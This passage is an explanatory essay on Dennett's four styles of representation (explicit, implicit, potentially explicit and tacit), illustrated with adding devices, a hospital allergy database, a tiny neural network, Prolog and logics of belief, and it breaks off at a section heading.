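# Explicit, implicit, potentially explicit and tacit representation

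## The question and the ideas it needs

Explicit, implicit, potentially explicit and tacit representation are four ways in which a system such as a brain, a computer program or a pocket calculator can carry information. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished them in the early 1980s in a paper called "Styles of Mental Representation". Most cognitive scientists at the time explained thinking as the manipulation of symbols stored in the head, and Dennett thought they had concentrated too much on storage. His distinctions apply to anything that behaves as if it knew something, and they concern the form in which it holds what it seems to know.

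Arithmetic provides a simple example. Three devices each have a keypad and a display, and each shows 4 when someone types in 2 + 2.

The first device has a table in its memory, with one line for every pair of numbers up to 99. Its program finds the line for 2 and 2 and copies out the answer.

The second device has no table. Its memory holds two axioms, in a notation where s(n) is the number after n, so that 2 is s(s(0)):

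- a + 0 = a
- a + s(b) = s(a + b)

Its program applies them until no plus sign is left. Given the question s(s(0)) + s(s(0)), the second axiom gives s(s(s(0)) + s(0)), and applying it again gives s(s(s(s(0)) + 0)). The first axiom then gives s(s(s(s(0)))), which is 4.

The third device adds in binary, where 2 is written 10, with one small circuit for each column. It stores neither sums nor axioms. Each circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and sends a carry to the next column when two or more are 1. When the device adds 10 and 10, the right-hand column outputs 0. The middle column gets two 1s, so it outputs 0 and sends a carry, which the third column outputs. The result is 100, which is binary for 4.

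Nobody could tell these devices apart by using the keypad, but they respond differently to damage. If we change one line of the first device's table to read 2 + 2 = 5, it gets that sum wrong and every other sum right. If we change the second device's first axiom to a + 0 = s(a), every sum comes out one too large. If we cut the third device's carry wire between the second and third columns, every sum that needs the wire comes out four too small, so 2 + 2 gives 0, 2 + 3 gives 1 and 3 + 3 gives 2. The three devices therefore hold the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 in different ways, and it is not obvious that the third holds it at all. Dennett's own example was a device of this third kind, a pocket calculator. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, compares it with a calculator that works from a look-up table.

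### Representation, vehicle and content

A representation is a state or structure that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Philosophers call standing for something "intentionality", or aboutness. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) contrasts a belief, which can be about icebergs, with an iceberg, which is not about anything.

A representation's content is what it stands for, and its vehicle is the physical thing that carries that content. In the first device, the vehicle of "2 + 2 = 4" is a row of electrical charges on a chip. The charges have a location and can be erased, unlike the content, which is a fact of arithmetic. Ink or a pattern of firing neurons could carry the same content.

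The possibility of being wrong matters more than it may seem to. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, shows why with a toy theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall puts a system into a certain state, and a white wall under a hidden red lamp puts it into the same state. The state then means "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", so it can never be mistaken. The most popular repair adds function to the theory. If evolution, learning or design gave the state the function of tracking red walls, then the state fails to perform that function when the white wall under the lamp causes it, and so it can be wrong.

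Many theorists add that a representation needs a user. A forester can learn a tree's age from the rings in its stump, but nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent nothing to the tree. Similarly, a table of sums stored on a chip would represent nothing to the computer if no program could reach it.

Martínez also separates indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which gets its receiver to do something. "2 + 2 = 4" is indicative. "Check the plug first" is imperative; it can be bad advice, but it cannot be false. The distinction helps with policies, which are settled ways of acting in a class of situations, whether or not anyone has written them down. If a system represents its policy, it may well represent it as an instruction instead of a statement of fact.

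Theorists disagree about which things represent. Hardly anyone thinks river pebbles do, and most theorists accept that some activity in the brain's visual areas does. Many cases in between are unclear, including the third device's wiring.

### Tokens and rules

A token is one physical occurrence of a symbol. The line "no, no, no" contains one word and three tokens of it. A system tokens a content when it contains a token that expresses that content. The first device permanently tokens "2 + 2 = 4" in its table. The third device tokens the question at its keypad and the answer at its display. It also tokens some interim results, but it tokens no rule of addition.

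Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, cautions that what matters is which tokens exist in the running system, including those it builds along the way, and that a search through the text of its program can miss these. In the second device, for example, neither the program nor the axioms contain the answer to 2 + 2, but the answer is in working memory by the end of the derivation.

Rules need a similar distinction. Behaviour conforms to a rule if it matches the rule, whatever produces it. A rubber band, in Cummins's example, conforms to the rule "if pulled, then stretch", although the rule plays no part in making it stretch. Following a rule takes more than conforming to it, and Cummins separates two things that people tend to mean by it. One is representing the rule. A repair program might store the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in" in its memory,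 where the program can consult it and reason from it. The other is executing the rule. Here the same words are an instruction in the program, and the machine does what they specify. Cummins thinks that executing a rule leaves a system much closer to the rubber band than to a person who knows the rule, because the system can't use the rule as a premise and no evidence can count for or against it.

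The case for the calculator seems a little stronger, because engineers designed its circuits to give answers that follow the rules of arithmetic, and nobody did anything like that for the rubber band. People disagree about whether this difference is enough to make the circuits a representation of arithmetic.

### Sentences in the head, or a way of predicting

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account on which knowing something requires a token of it. His language of thought hypothesis holds that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the head. Spitzer illustrates this with the inference from "Socrates is short and Socrates is ugly" to "Socrates is short". One part of the brain serves as a symbol for the first half, another serves as a symbol for the second, and a further structure joins them. A process that responds only to the shape of this structure then detaches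 the first half, much as a logic student can derive "S" from "S & U" without knowing what the letters stand for.

Belief, on this picture, is a relation to such a symbol. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, to believe that Elvis is dead is to stand in the right relation to an inner representation with that content, and to fear or regret that he is dead is to stand in some other relation to the same representation. Fodor took beliefs this literally because everyday psychology works so well. People constantly predict one another's behavior by working out who believes and wants what. The method is remarkably reliable and has no substitute, so Fodor concluded that beliefs and desires really exist, and he expected cognitive science to find them.

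Dennett accepted the success but drew a different conclusion. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its material make-up and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes the thing will do what it was built to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

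The intentional stance works on people, most animals and some machines. A chess computer avoids taking your knight because it "knows" that this would lead to losing its rook. A thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. Dennett meant this literally, because he held that to be a believer in the fullest sense is just to be a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity.

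Dennett thought beliefs seem so much like stored sentences because of language. He imagined a diner who asks for some baked beans and is asked how many, though the diner had no number in mind. Speech constantly forces that kind of precision on people, and they get the impression that the exact sentence was inside them from the start.

Critics have found this too thin. If two quite different sets of beliefs predicted somebody's behaviour equally well, Dennett would say there was no fact of the matter about which set the person held. He still called himself a moderate realist, because he thought the patterns in behaviour are real.

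The three devices behave the same way, so on the intentional stance each believes that 2 + 2 = 4. Requiring a token is too strict, because before anyone touches the keypad only the first device passes, and the second and third both fail although they work quite differently. To tell all three apart, we have to look at the machinery without requiring a sentence for everything the machine seems to know.

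### What a language model is

The same question arises for language models, whose machinery nobody designed by hand. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Software first cuts the text into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words (engineers just say "tokens"), and turns each one into a list of numbers. A long series of layers then transforms these numbers using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The values that the layers compute for a particular input are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every text token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights, of which a large model has many billions, so that the model gets better at predicting real text.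 Developers usually follow this with further rounds that reward good answers. A trained model will answer 4 when somebody asks for 2 + 2. Nobody typed that fact into the weights, and we can't tell by glancing at them whether they work more like the table, the axioms or the wiring.

### Two texts by Dennett

Dennett reviewed Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) in *Mind* in 1977, and reprinted the review, "A Cure for the Common Code?", in *Brainstorms* (1978). Fodor had inferred that if calculations about beliefs and preferences predict what a creature will do, the creature must contain states that mirror the steps of those calculations. Dennett complained that this was too fast. He asked readers to imagine that hamsters make decisions as good Bayesians would, weighing their options by correctly calculated probabilities. By Fodor's reasoning, the hamster would have to contain tokens of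 probability formulas, and Dennett confessed to "disbelieving it utterly". The remark about a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" comes from the same page.

"Styles of Mental Representation" is a separate, later text. It appeared in volume 83 of the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, for the 1982–83 session, so some references date it to 1982 (Spitzer) and others to 1983 (the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Daniel C. Dennett*). Dennett reprinted it in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), followed by a new piece, "The Language of Thought Reconsidered".

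The four categories come from this second text. Dennett did not introduce the chess program as an example of tacit representation, though readers who confuse the two texts may think he did. In the chess passage he used only one of the four terms, "explicit", and he used it to say what the program lacked. Cummins, who opened his essay by quoting the passage, sorted the possibilities with his own scheme.

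### The four categories

The three devices provide an example of each category, but one example fits two. In the second device, "2 + 2 = 4" is implicit because it follows from the axioms, and potentially explicit because the device can derive it. If a sum is so long that the device would run out of memory before finishing it, the answer is still implicit, but it is not potentially explicit because the device can never derive it.

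| Category | How the system holds the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | As a physical token that the system can find, read and use | The line "2 + 2 = 4" in the first device's table |
| Implicit | As a logical consequence of its explicit tokens, whether or not it could work this out | A sum that the second device's axioms settle but that is too long for its memory |
| Potentially explicit | Not stored, but derivable with the means it has | "2 + 2 = 4" in the second device before anyone asks |
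| Tacit | Built into how it works, so that it acts accordingly without consulting any token | The rules of addition in the third device's wiring |

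## Explicit representation

Dennett explained his other three categories by how they differ from explicit representation. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes his definition of explicit representation in full. Information is explicit in a system if and only if four conditions hold. There must be "a physically structured object", such as a formula or a string of symbols. It must be "in the functionally relevant place in the system". Its elements must have "a semantics or interpretation". And the system must have "a provision (a mechanism of some sort) for reading or parsing the formula".

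A small hospital's database illustrates each condition. It has a table of allergies, in which the row "17, penicillin" means that patient 17 is allergic to penicillin. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing program looks up the patient's number in the table and refuses the order if the drug in that row matches the one ordered.

If a clerk deletes the row, the token is gone, and the program accepts an order of penicillin for patient 17. If the program later refused such an order, that would not show that the token was back. The hospital might have run out of penicillin, so that the program refuses every order for it, including one for patient 18, who has no allergy and may need the drug.

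The clerk might instead type the row into the billing department's notes, which are on the same disk but which the prescribing program never reads. The relevant place depends on the job. The billing program can find the row and use it, so the allergy is explicit for billing but not for prescribing.

Semantics is missing if the software pads empty fields with random letters and patient 17's row contains "qxv". The program can find this string, copy it and compare it with the order, but "qxv" doesn't stand for any drug. If a typing mistake put "aspirin" in the row instead, the row would have semantics, because "aspirin" stands for a drug, but it would falsely represent the patient as allergic to aspirin.

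The program that reads the table can also fail. Suppose the hospital switches its table to the international drug codes, in which J01C covers the penicillins, and nobody updates the program. A pharmacist with the code list could understand the row, but the program compares "J01C" with "penicillin", finds no match and accepts the order. From the outside, this failure looks the same as the one caused by the misplaced row, but moving the row won't fix it.

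O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, illustrate the definition with a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. The symbols are the structured objects, and the head is the reading mechanism. The machine's user interprets the symbols. The head only has to tell them apart, so whatever reads a token need not understand it.

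### Representation to a system

It can be unclear which system a token belongs to. Cummins discusses a chess program, CHESS, that has an instruction to update its record of the position whenever the opponent moves. The text of the program may well be in a file on the disk. It is a string of symbols with a meaning, and the mechanism that reads it is the interpreter, a separate program that carries out the instructions one by one. All of Dennett's conditions seem to hold.

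But CHESS never opens the file, so Cummins concludes that the instructions are representations to the interpreter and not to CHESS. The record of the position, however, is a representation to CHESS, because CHESS consults it when choosing a move. If engineers built the same chess player as a special-purpose chip, there would be no file or interpreter, and nothing would represent the instructions, but the chip would still keep a record of the position.

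So we have to ask what a token is explicit to. In the hospital, the allergy row is explicit to the prescribing program, while the rule for refusing matching orders is explicit to the interpreter. Programmers can usually ignore the difference, and Cummins thinks it matters to them only when a system has to change its own rules. If the hospital wanted the program to revise its refusal rule from experience, the rule would have to be stored where the program could read and rewrite it.

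Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, accepts that explicit content needs a user but denies that the whole system has to be able to use it. The user can be quite a small part of the system. For example, much of the information in the visual system never reaches the rest of the mind.

### The form of the symbol

Dennett required an explicit representation to be an object with structure, and Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn required a particular kind of structure. Steiner quotes Fodor's version, in which explicit information is information encoded by "'syntactical' (if you prefer, by intrinsic) features" of a representation. Syntactic features are those a mechanism can respond to without grasping meaning, such as which letters a string contains and in what order. Intrinsic features are those a thing has regardless of its history or surroundings.

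By Fodor's criterion, the allergy table represents patient 17's allergy explicitly, but it also carries information that is not explicit. Only nurses can add rows to the table, so the row for patient 17 is good evidence that a nurse once logged in. That information depends on how the row got there, and no letters in the row encode it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted complex thoughts to have physical parts as well. In a 1988 passage quoted by O'Brien and Opie, they say that when one symbol is part of another, some physical relation in the brain corresponds to "part of", and that these physical properties cause the system's behaviour. The inference about Socrates relied on parts of this kind. Fodor insisted on form because he thought that only explicit contents cause behaviour, and that they do so through their form. He and Pylyshyn did not require rules to be explicit, and thought some had to be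 wired in.

Steiner has two complaints about this. One is that brains don't seem to contain such symbols. Neuroscientists have not found single neurons, or fixed groups of neurons, that are each dedicated to a single content. Fodor's side can reply that their theory describes thinking at a higher level than neurons. Steiner answers that if any feature of a mental representation depends on how the brain physically stores it, explicitness does. That seems right, though it doesn't refute the rest of Fodor's theory, and Steiner doesn't claim it does.

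The other complaint is that syntax may not be intrinsic. Steiner quotes the philosopher Stephen Stich, who held that a brain state's syntactic type depends on how it interacts with other states. The same is true of symbols in the hospital's program. "Penicillin" and "PENICILLIN" have different shapes, but they are one symbol if the program ignores capitalization and two if it doesn't, and we can't tell which from the letters alone. Fodor himself allowed, in a footnote, that any property that brings a symbol under causal laws could serve as a syntactic one. If so, his extra condition adds little, because a symbol's syntax is whatever the reader responds to, and Dennett had already required a reader.

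### Three kinds of storage

Steiner distinguishes local, distributed and superposed storage, and whether something is explicit partly depends on which kind a system uses.

In local storage, each content has its own vehicle, which carries no other content. The allergy table is local because each allergy has its own row, which a clerk can point to.

In distributed storage, the vehicle is a pattern across several units, none of which means anything alone. The allergy table is also distributed at the level of binary digits. Computers usually store the letter p as the eight digits 01110000, and no single digit stands for p or for anything else about the drug. This does not matter for Fodor's purposes, because each group of digits encodes one letter at a time, and the letter means the same wherever it appears.

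In superposed storage the same units hold several contents at once. A very small neural network can do this. Its job is to give the ward number of two patients, Ahmed and Bell. It has two inputs, each with a connection weight. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Ahmed's code is 1 and 1, Bell's is 1 and −1, and the weights are 4 and 2:

- Ahmed: (4 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 6
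- Bell: (4 × 1) + (2 × −1) = 2

Neither weight is the record of Ahmed's ward. If we change the first weight from 4 to 5, the network puts Ahmed on ward 7 and Bell on ward 3, so both answers are wrong. If Ahmed moves to ward 8 and Bell stays put, both weights have to change, to 5 and 3, whereas a clerk using a table would edit one line.

Overlap can also be partial. One group of neurons might share some members with a second group and others with a third, and we could still tell the three apart. Steiner thinks total overlap mostly occurs when a system stores information it isn't currently using, as in the weights here. While the network is processing Ahmed, it also has activations, namely the inputs 1 and 1 and the output 6.

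### Can connection weights be explicit?

Many networks, including language models, keep most of what they have learned in their weights, so it matters whether weights can meet Dennett's definition. Weights easily meet two of his conditions. They are physically present, as numbers on a chip or as the strengths of connections between neurons, and they are in the right place, because every answer depends on them.

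Semantics is harder. The weight 4 by itself doesn't represent anything about wards. The pair of weights can be interpreted, because anyone who knows the patients' codes can work out from 4 and 2 that Ahmed is on ward 6 and Bell is on ward 2. But no part of the pair is about Ahmed alone.

The reading condition causes the most trouble. The network multiplies by its weights, but no further step interprets them. The computer running the network does fetch 4 and 2 from memory, which might seem to satisfy the condition, but Cummins's point about the chess program applies here too. Those tokens represent the numbers 4 and 2 to the software that runs the network.

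Most writers exclude weights from explicit representation. Chandler reports a widespread feeling that the information in a system's weights isn't information "for the system", because the system can't judge it to be true or false or reason further with it. O'Brien and Opie exclude it because one setting of the weights stores everything the network knows, with no separate object for each item. They count stable patterns of activation as explicit because, they argue, each pattern is a distinct physical object with a single content, and other parts of the system respond to its structure.

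Steiner reaches a similar conclusion with a looser test. A content is explicit at a given time only if a distinct structure has the function of carrying it at that time. The structure may be scattered and may share units with others, as long as we can assign it one content. Weights fail this test because they overlap completely. Steiner adds that they still play a causal role, since the knowledge in them affects every answer.

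In 1999 the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed a simpler definition, on which knowledge explicitly represents a content when some internal state has the function of indicating that content. Training arguably gives weights this function, so they would count as explicit representations. Steiner objects that every representation would then be explicit, and it would be hard to say what the term "implicit" was for.

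In 1990, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued instead that explicitness depends on how easily a system can get at information and use it, and he set the limit at a fixed amount of time. If the hospital encrypted its allergy table so heavily that each row took an hour to decode, the allergy would still be explicit for Dennett but not for Kirsh.

Chandler thinks this matters little, because once the program has decoded the row there is an explicit token anyway. But the philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin took the idea further than Kirsh by dropping the requirement of a distinct physical vehicle, which he seems to have kept. They count information in a network's weights as explicit if the network can easily retrieve it and use it in a variety of ways.

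Steiner objects that this account confuses information a system can access with information it is currently accessing. Ahmed's ward number would be explicit in the network whether or not a nurse was looking him up. The account also excludes too much, because a specialised part of the brain might hold a definite representation that no other part can use.

Neither side's criteria are entirely satisfactory. *Does explicitness help?* (Church 1999), a reply to O'Brien and Opie, found that their argument did not make sense on either of two obvious readings of "explicit", as stored in discrete objects or as active instead of potentially active. Still, the ward network seems a fairly clear case of storing a fact in weights without representing it explicitly there. It can pick out the fact about Ahmed only by running Ahmed's code through the weights, which produces a new token, the 6 at the output.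 A larger network could be different if some of its weights served only one fact and another part of the network could inspect them.

### Explicit, conscious and reportable

Psychologists usually use "explicit knowledge" to mean knowledge that people can bring to mind and put into words. Steiner traces much confusion to this second use of "explicit", which describes a person's relation to a content rather than the vehicle that carries the content. Most of what the visual system processes, for example, never becomes conscious, although much of it probably has vehicles of its own.

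Most cognitive scientists agree that explicit representations can be unconscious. Fodor wrote that "practically all psychologically interesting cognitive states are unconscious", and thought that the ones that have causal effects are explicit.

In a well-known study published in 1983, the psychologist Anthony Marcel flashed a word at people, quickly covered it with a pattern, and asked which of two other words was more like it in meaning or appearance. People did better than chance even when the pattern came 5 to 10 milliseconds too soon for them to tell reliably that there had been a word. Some said they felt silly choosing. Their brains had evidently processed the word, and the natural explanation is that they had represented it.

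O'Brien and Opie dispute this, because they hold that conscious experience is the same thing as explicit representation in the brain's networks. They point out that the effect appears only very close to the threshold, where people might occasionally become conscious of the word. They also quote Richard Corteen, a pioneer of experiments that played a different message into each ear, who later admitted he had never been sure that people weren't briefly aware of the message they were meant to ignore.

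In *Neural activation, information, and phenomenal consciousness* (1999), Max Velmans replied to them that an unconscious representation can be explicit in the relevant sense by having a well-formed meaning and causal effects.

Even if O'Brien and Opie are right, "explicit" doesn't mean "conscious". They begin with Dennett's definition, work out which states of a network meet it, and then propose that in brains those states are the conscious ones. The proposal could turn out to be false, which would be impossible if the two words meant the same thing. It also covers only networks of neurons, so it doesn't imply that the hospital's table is conscious.

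Explicitly representing something also differs from being able to report it. O'Brien and Opie cite work showing that recognition tests pick up items that people fail to recall aloud. Similarly, the prescribing program might show only "Order refused" and have no command for displaying the reason. The allergy would still be explicitly represented, but no doctor could get the program to report it. Conversely, the calculator with two axioms can report sums that it has never stored.

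## What follows from the store and what can be derived from it

The program that refuses penicillin for patient 17 relies on a row in a table, but most of what people and programs seem to know is not stored as a separate entry. Dennett's implicit and potentially explicit categories both cover information beyond what is stored, and people often confuse the two.

### Two sets

Let B be the set of sentences that a system stores explicitly. Two larger sets depend on it:

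- Cn(B), the consequences of B, contains every sentence that must be true if all the sentences in B are true.
- D(B) contains every sentence that the system can produce, starting from B, with the rules, time and memory it has.

Information outside the store B is implicit if it is in Cn(B), the set of sentences that follow from B, and potentially explicit if it is in D(B), the set of sentences the system can derive from B. Both sets include B, because every sentence follows from itself and the system can copy a stored sentence. Giving the system more memory may enlarge D(B), but it doesn't change Cn(B), which depends only on the stored sentences and the choice of logic.

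Dennett's example in "Styles of Mental Representation" is a machine that stores Euclid's axioms and definitions and prints theorems. Suppose its memory is large enough for it to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but too small for it to prove Pythagoras's theorem. Both theorems are implicit once the axioms are stored, but only the one about angles is potentially explicit. A bigger memory might allow the machine to prove Pythagoras's theorem, but no memory would be big enough for every theorem, because only finitely many proofs fit into a given space and the axioms have infinitely many consequences.

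For the Euclid machine, D(B) is the part of Cn(B) that the machine can reach, because its rules never lead from true sentences to a false one. Other systems can derive things that don't follow from their store, and can also miss easy consequences for reasons unrelated to size.

### A route that Prolog cannot find

Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s, shows both. A Prolog program is a list of facts and rules. The user asks a question, and the Prolog system tries to prove the answer from the list. This program describes one-way streets between three places (":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any place):

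- `street(a, b).` There is a street from a to b.
- `street(b, c).` There is a street from b to c.
- `route(X, Y) :- route(X, Z), street(Z, Y).` The long rule: there is a route from X to Y if there is a route from X to some place Z and a street from Z to Y.
- `route(X, Y) :- street(X, Y).` The short rule: there is a route from X to Y if there is a street from X to Y.

The list entails that there is a route from a to c, because the short rule makes the street from a to b a route and the long rule extends that route along the street from b to c.

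When a user asks for `route(a, c)`, Prolog works backwards from the question. It tries the lines of the program from top to bottom, and the conditions within a line from left to right. The long rule comes before the short one, so Prolog first looks for a route from a to some Z. That is another question about routes, so Prolog starts again at the top, reaches the long rule, and looks for a route from a to some other Z. It never reaches the short rule or looks at any street. In principle this goes on forever, but in practice Prolog stops with an error when the memory is full.

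If the programmer swaps the two rules, Prolog answers the question. It now tries the short rule first and finds no street from a to c, so it turns to the long rule, which requires a route from a to some Z. The short rule supplies b as Z, and there is a street from b to c, so the answer is yes. The program still contains the same four sentences and has the same consequences, but D(B) has gained a sentence.

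Prolog's rule of inference, called resolution, is strong enough to prove any consequence of this simple kind from sentences of this kind. The original program fails because Prolog follows one line of search to the end before it tries another. A system that tried every one-step proof, then every two-step proof and so on would find the route, though it would have to keep many unfinished proofs in memory. The original program also works in the many Prolog systems that now have a setting called tabling, provided it is switched on. Tabling makes the system keep a record of the questions it is already working on. D(B) therefore depends on the order of the sentences, the method of search and the settings, so the stored sentences alone do not determine it.

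### An answer that no stored sentence entails

With the same four lines loaded, the user types `X is 17 * 23`, and Prolog returns 391. The program contains nothing about numbers. The word `is` makes Prolog pass the multiplication to a built-in routine. Programmers call this procedural attachment, because the answer comes from a procedure rather than from stored sentences.

Logical consequence is usually defined so that a sentence follows from B only if it is true on every interpretation of the non-logical words that makes B true. This keeps 17 × 23 = 391 out of Cn(B) when B contains only sentences about streets, because reading "×" as "plus" makes the equation false and leaves those sentences true. If a sentence followed from B whenever it couldn't be false while B was true, every mathematical truth would follow from every store, because mathematical truths can't be false, and even a thermostat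 would implicitly represent Pythagoras's theorem.

The third device, which adds with circuits, stores no sentences, so B is empty and Cn(B) contains only truths of logic such as "if it is raining, it is raining". D(B) contains every sum the display has room for, so these sums are potentially explicit without being implicit. The rules of addition in the device's wiring aren't implicit either, and they aren't potentially explicit, because the device can't display them.

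Systems whose rules include shortcuts can also derive false conclusions from a true store, even though everything that follows from such a store is true. The hospital's prescribing program accepts an order for penicillin if it finds no row for the patient in the allergy table. In effect it concludes that the patient has no allergy, which doesn't follow from the table and will be wrong whenever a nurse has forgotten to record an allergy. Prolog treats "not" in the same way, counting a sentence as false if it has searched for a proof and failed.

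Euclid himself took one such step. The first theorem in his *Elements* is that an equilateral triangle can be constructed on any line segment. He draws a circle around each end of the segment, with the segment as radius, and uses a point where the circles cross as the third corner. But his postulates don't guarantee that the circles cross. Suppose the plane contained only points with rational coordinates, and the segment ran from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The postulates, on their usual reading, would still hold. But the circles would have to meet at a height of √3/2, which is irrational, so they would share no point. Euclid relied on the diagram, where anyone can see that the circles cross. Modern versions of his geometry add an axiom to fill the gap, and Dennett's machine would also need one to derive the theorem.

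### A digit of pi

At the other extreme, a store can have consequences that no machine will ever derive. If a computer stores the axioms of arithmetic and the infinite series π = 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …, those sentences determine every decimal digit of pi. People have computed hundreds of trillions of digits, so a great many are potentially explicit for a large enough machine.

Every known way of computing the digit at position 10^1000 takes vastly more than 10^120 elementary operations. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about that many since it began. Exactly one of the ten sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on is in Cn(B), but nobody will ever know which unless someone finds a far faster method.

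It seems odd to say that the computer carries this information, but Dennett's definition implies that it does. He was aware that a system cannot derive much of what is implicit in it.

### Beliefs nobody has considered

Philosophers wanted these categories because people seem to believe far more than they could have stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts gives an example from Dennett's review of Fodor, that most people believe zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, and a million similar things, though they have never considered them. Anyone who can count also believes that 1,000,001 is greater than 4, that 1,000,002 is greater than 4, and so on without end. A finite brain can't have a separate token for each of these beliefs.

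One obvious solution is to say that people store a core of sentences, B, and also believe whatever lies within reach of it. That could mean what follows logically from the core, Cn(B), or what the person can derive from it, D(B). The choice matters for the belief that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. "No wild animal wears clothes" would entail it, but few people are likely to have stored that sentence either. More probably they work out the belief about zebras when asked, reasoning that someone would have to make the overcoats and button them, and that a herd of zebras in overcoats would have been on television. This reasoning is sensible, but its premises could all be true and its conclusion false, so the belief seems to be in D(B) but not in Cn(B).

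However, D(B) includes too much to be an account of belief. Most adults could work out 17 × 23 with a pencil, but few would say they believed the answer was 391 before they did so. An unconsidered belief apparently has to be easy to derive, and it is hard to say how easy. Kirsh's proposal to define explicitness by a time limit would be more attractive here than it was for the allergy table, though any particular limit would be arbitrary.

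Dennett had a second reason for thinking that people believe more than they store. In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981), he imagined that Jacques shoots his uncle dead in Trafalgar Square. Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in the *Guardian*, and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four now believe that a Frenchman has committed murder in Trafalgar Square. None of them need have thought of that sentence, and their memories differ, since Jacques remembers firing the gun and Boris remembers reading some lines of Russian.

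The four stores may have no sentence in common, but the one about the Frenchman can be derived from each of them. The shared belief is useful for prediction. If a guide tells each man that no Frenchman has ever killed anybody in the square, Tom, Boris and Sherlock will say that the guide is wrong, and Jacques will at least know it. A psychologist who described only the stored tokens would have four different descriptions and might miss what the men have in common.

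### Logical omniscience

The simplest theory would be that people believe everything in Cn(B), and the standard logic of belief has that result. Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that a person believes a sentence if it is true in every possible world that fits what the person believes. On this account, a child who knows the rules of chess believes the correct answer to whether White can force a win, because the rules settle the answer and it is therefore the same in every world that fits her beliefs. She also believes every truth of logic, however long. If she holds two contradictory beliefs, she believes everything, because no possible world fits both of them.

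Logicians call this result logical omniscience, and it is absurd as a description of any real person. If people were logically omniscient, some ciphers would be useless. RSA encryption, for example, publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. The primes follow from that number by arithmetic, so a logically omniscient eavesdropper would know them. RSA is secure only while the primes are outside every eavesdropper's D(B).

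Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) dealt with the problem by separating two kinds of belief. Explicit beliefs are those the agent actually holds, and implicit beliefs are whatever would have to be true if the explicit ones were. For implicit belief, Levesque kept possible worlds, each of which makes every sentence either true or false. For explicit belief, he used what he called situations, which can leave a sentence without a truth value or make it both true and false.

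Suppose an agent has stored "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off". Logicians treat the conditional as "it is not raining, or the match is off". The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation that fits the store. In one such situation, "it is raining" is both true and false, and "the match is off" has no value. Both stored sentences are true there, the second because "it is not raining" is true. But "the match is off" is not true there, so the agent doesn't explicitly believe it. The agent does believe it implicitly, because it is true in every proper world where both stored sentences are true.

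Levesque's "implicit" therefore matches Cn(B). He defines it in terms of possible worlds, without reference to rules, time or memory. In his sense, the route from a to c is implicit in the Prolog program whichever rule comes first, but 17 × 23 = 391 is not. A reader who took the word to mean "what the agent could work out" would get both cases wrong.

Levesque's "explicit" does not quite match Dennett's either. An agent that has stored "it is raining" also explicitly believes "it is raining or zebras wear overcoats", although it has no token of that. Explicit beliefs in his sense are more like D(B) for a system with one method of inference that takes very little computation. The store and the question are both lists of "or" statements, and the agent explicitly believes the question if each statement in it contains all the alternatives of some statement in the store. The agent explicitly believes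 "it is raining or zebras wear overcoats" because it contains "it is raining", but does not explicitly believe "the match is off", which contains neither stored sentence.

A computer can check this by comparing every statement in the question with every statement in the store, and the time needed grows no faster than the length of the question multiplied by the length of the store. Every known method for checking implicit belief takes exponential time in some cases. Levesque wanted a logic that was realistic as well as practical for computers, but it is not very realistic about people, because most would see at once that the match is off.

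*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern (1985), extended Levesque's logic to several agents who have beliefs about one another's beliefs. It also offered a logic in which, roughly, an agent must be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it, so someone who has never heard of zebras has no beliefs about whether they wear overcoats. This requirement doesn't help much with the chess player, who has all the concepts she needs.

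Kurt Konolige's *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, based on his 1984 doctoral thesis at Stanford, came closer to D(B). It gives each agent a set of sentences and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete, and counts everything the agent can derive with those rules as a belief. An agent without a rule for proof by contradiction, for example, lacks any belief that can be derived only with that rule. However, an agent with good rules and no limit on the length of its proofs will believe a great deal that no person could work out. A modeller can add a limit, but then faces the earlier problem of deciding how long a proof may be.

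Lorini and Romero's *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* defines an agent's explicit beliefs as the facts in its belief base and its implicit beliefs as all the facts deducible from that base. "Deducible" here means that a deduction exists, whether or not the agent could find it, so the implicit beliefs are again Cn(B) rather than D(B).

### Whether implied information explains anything

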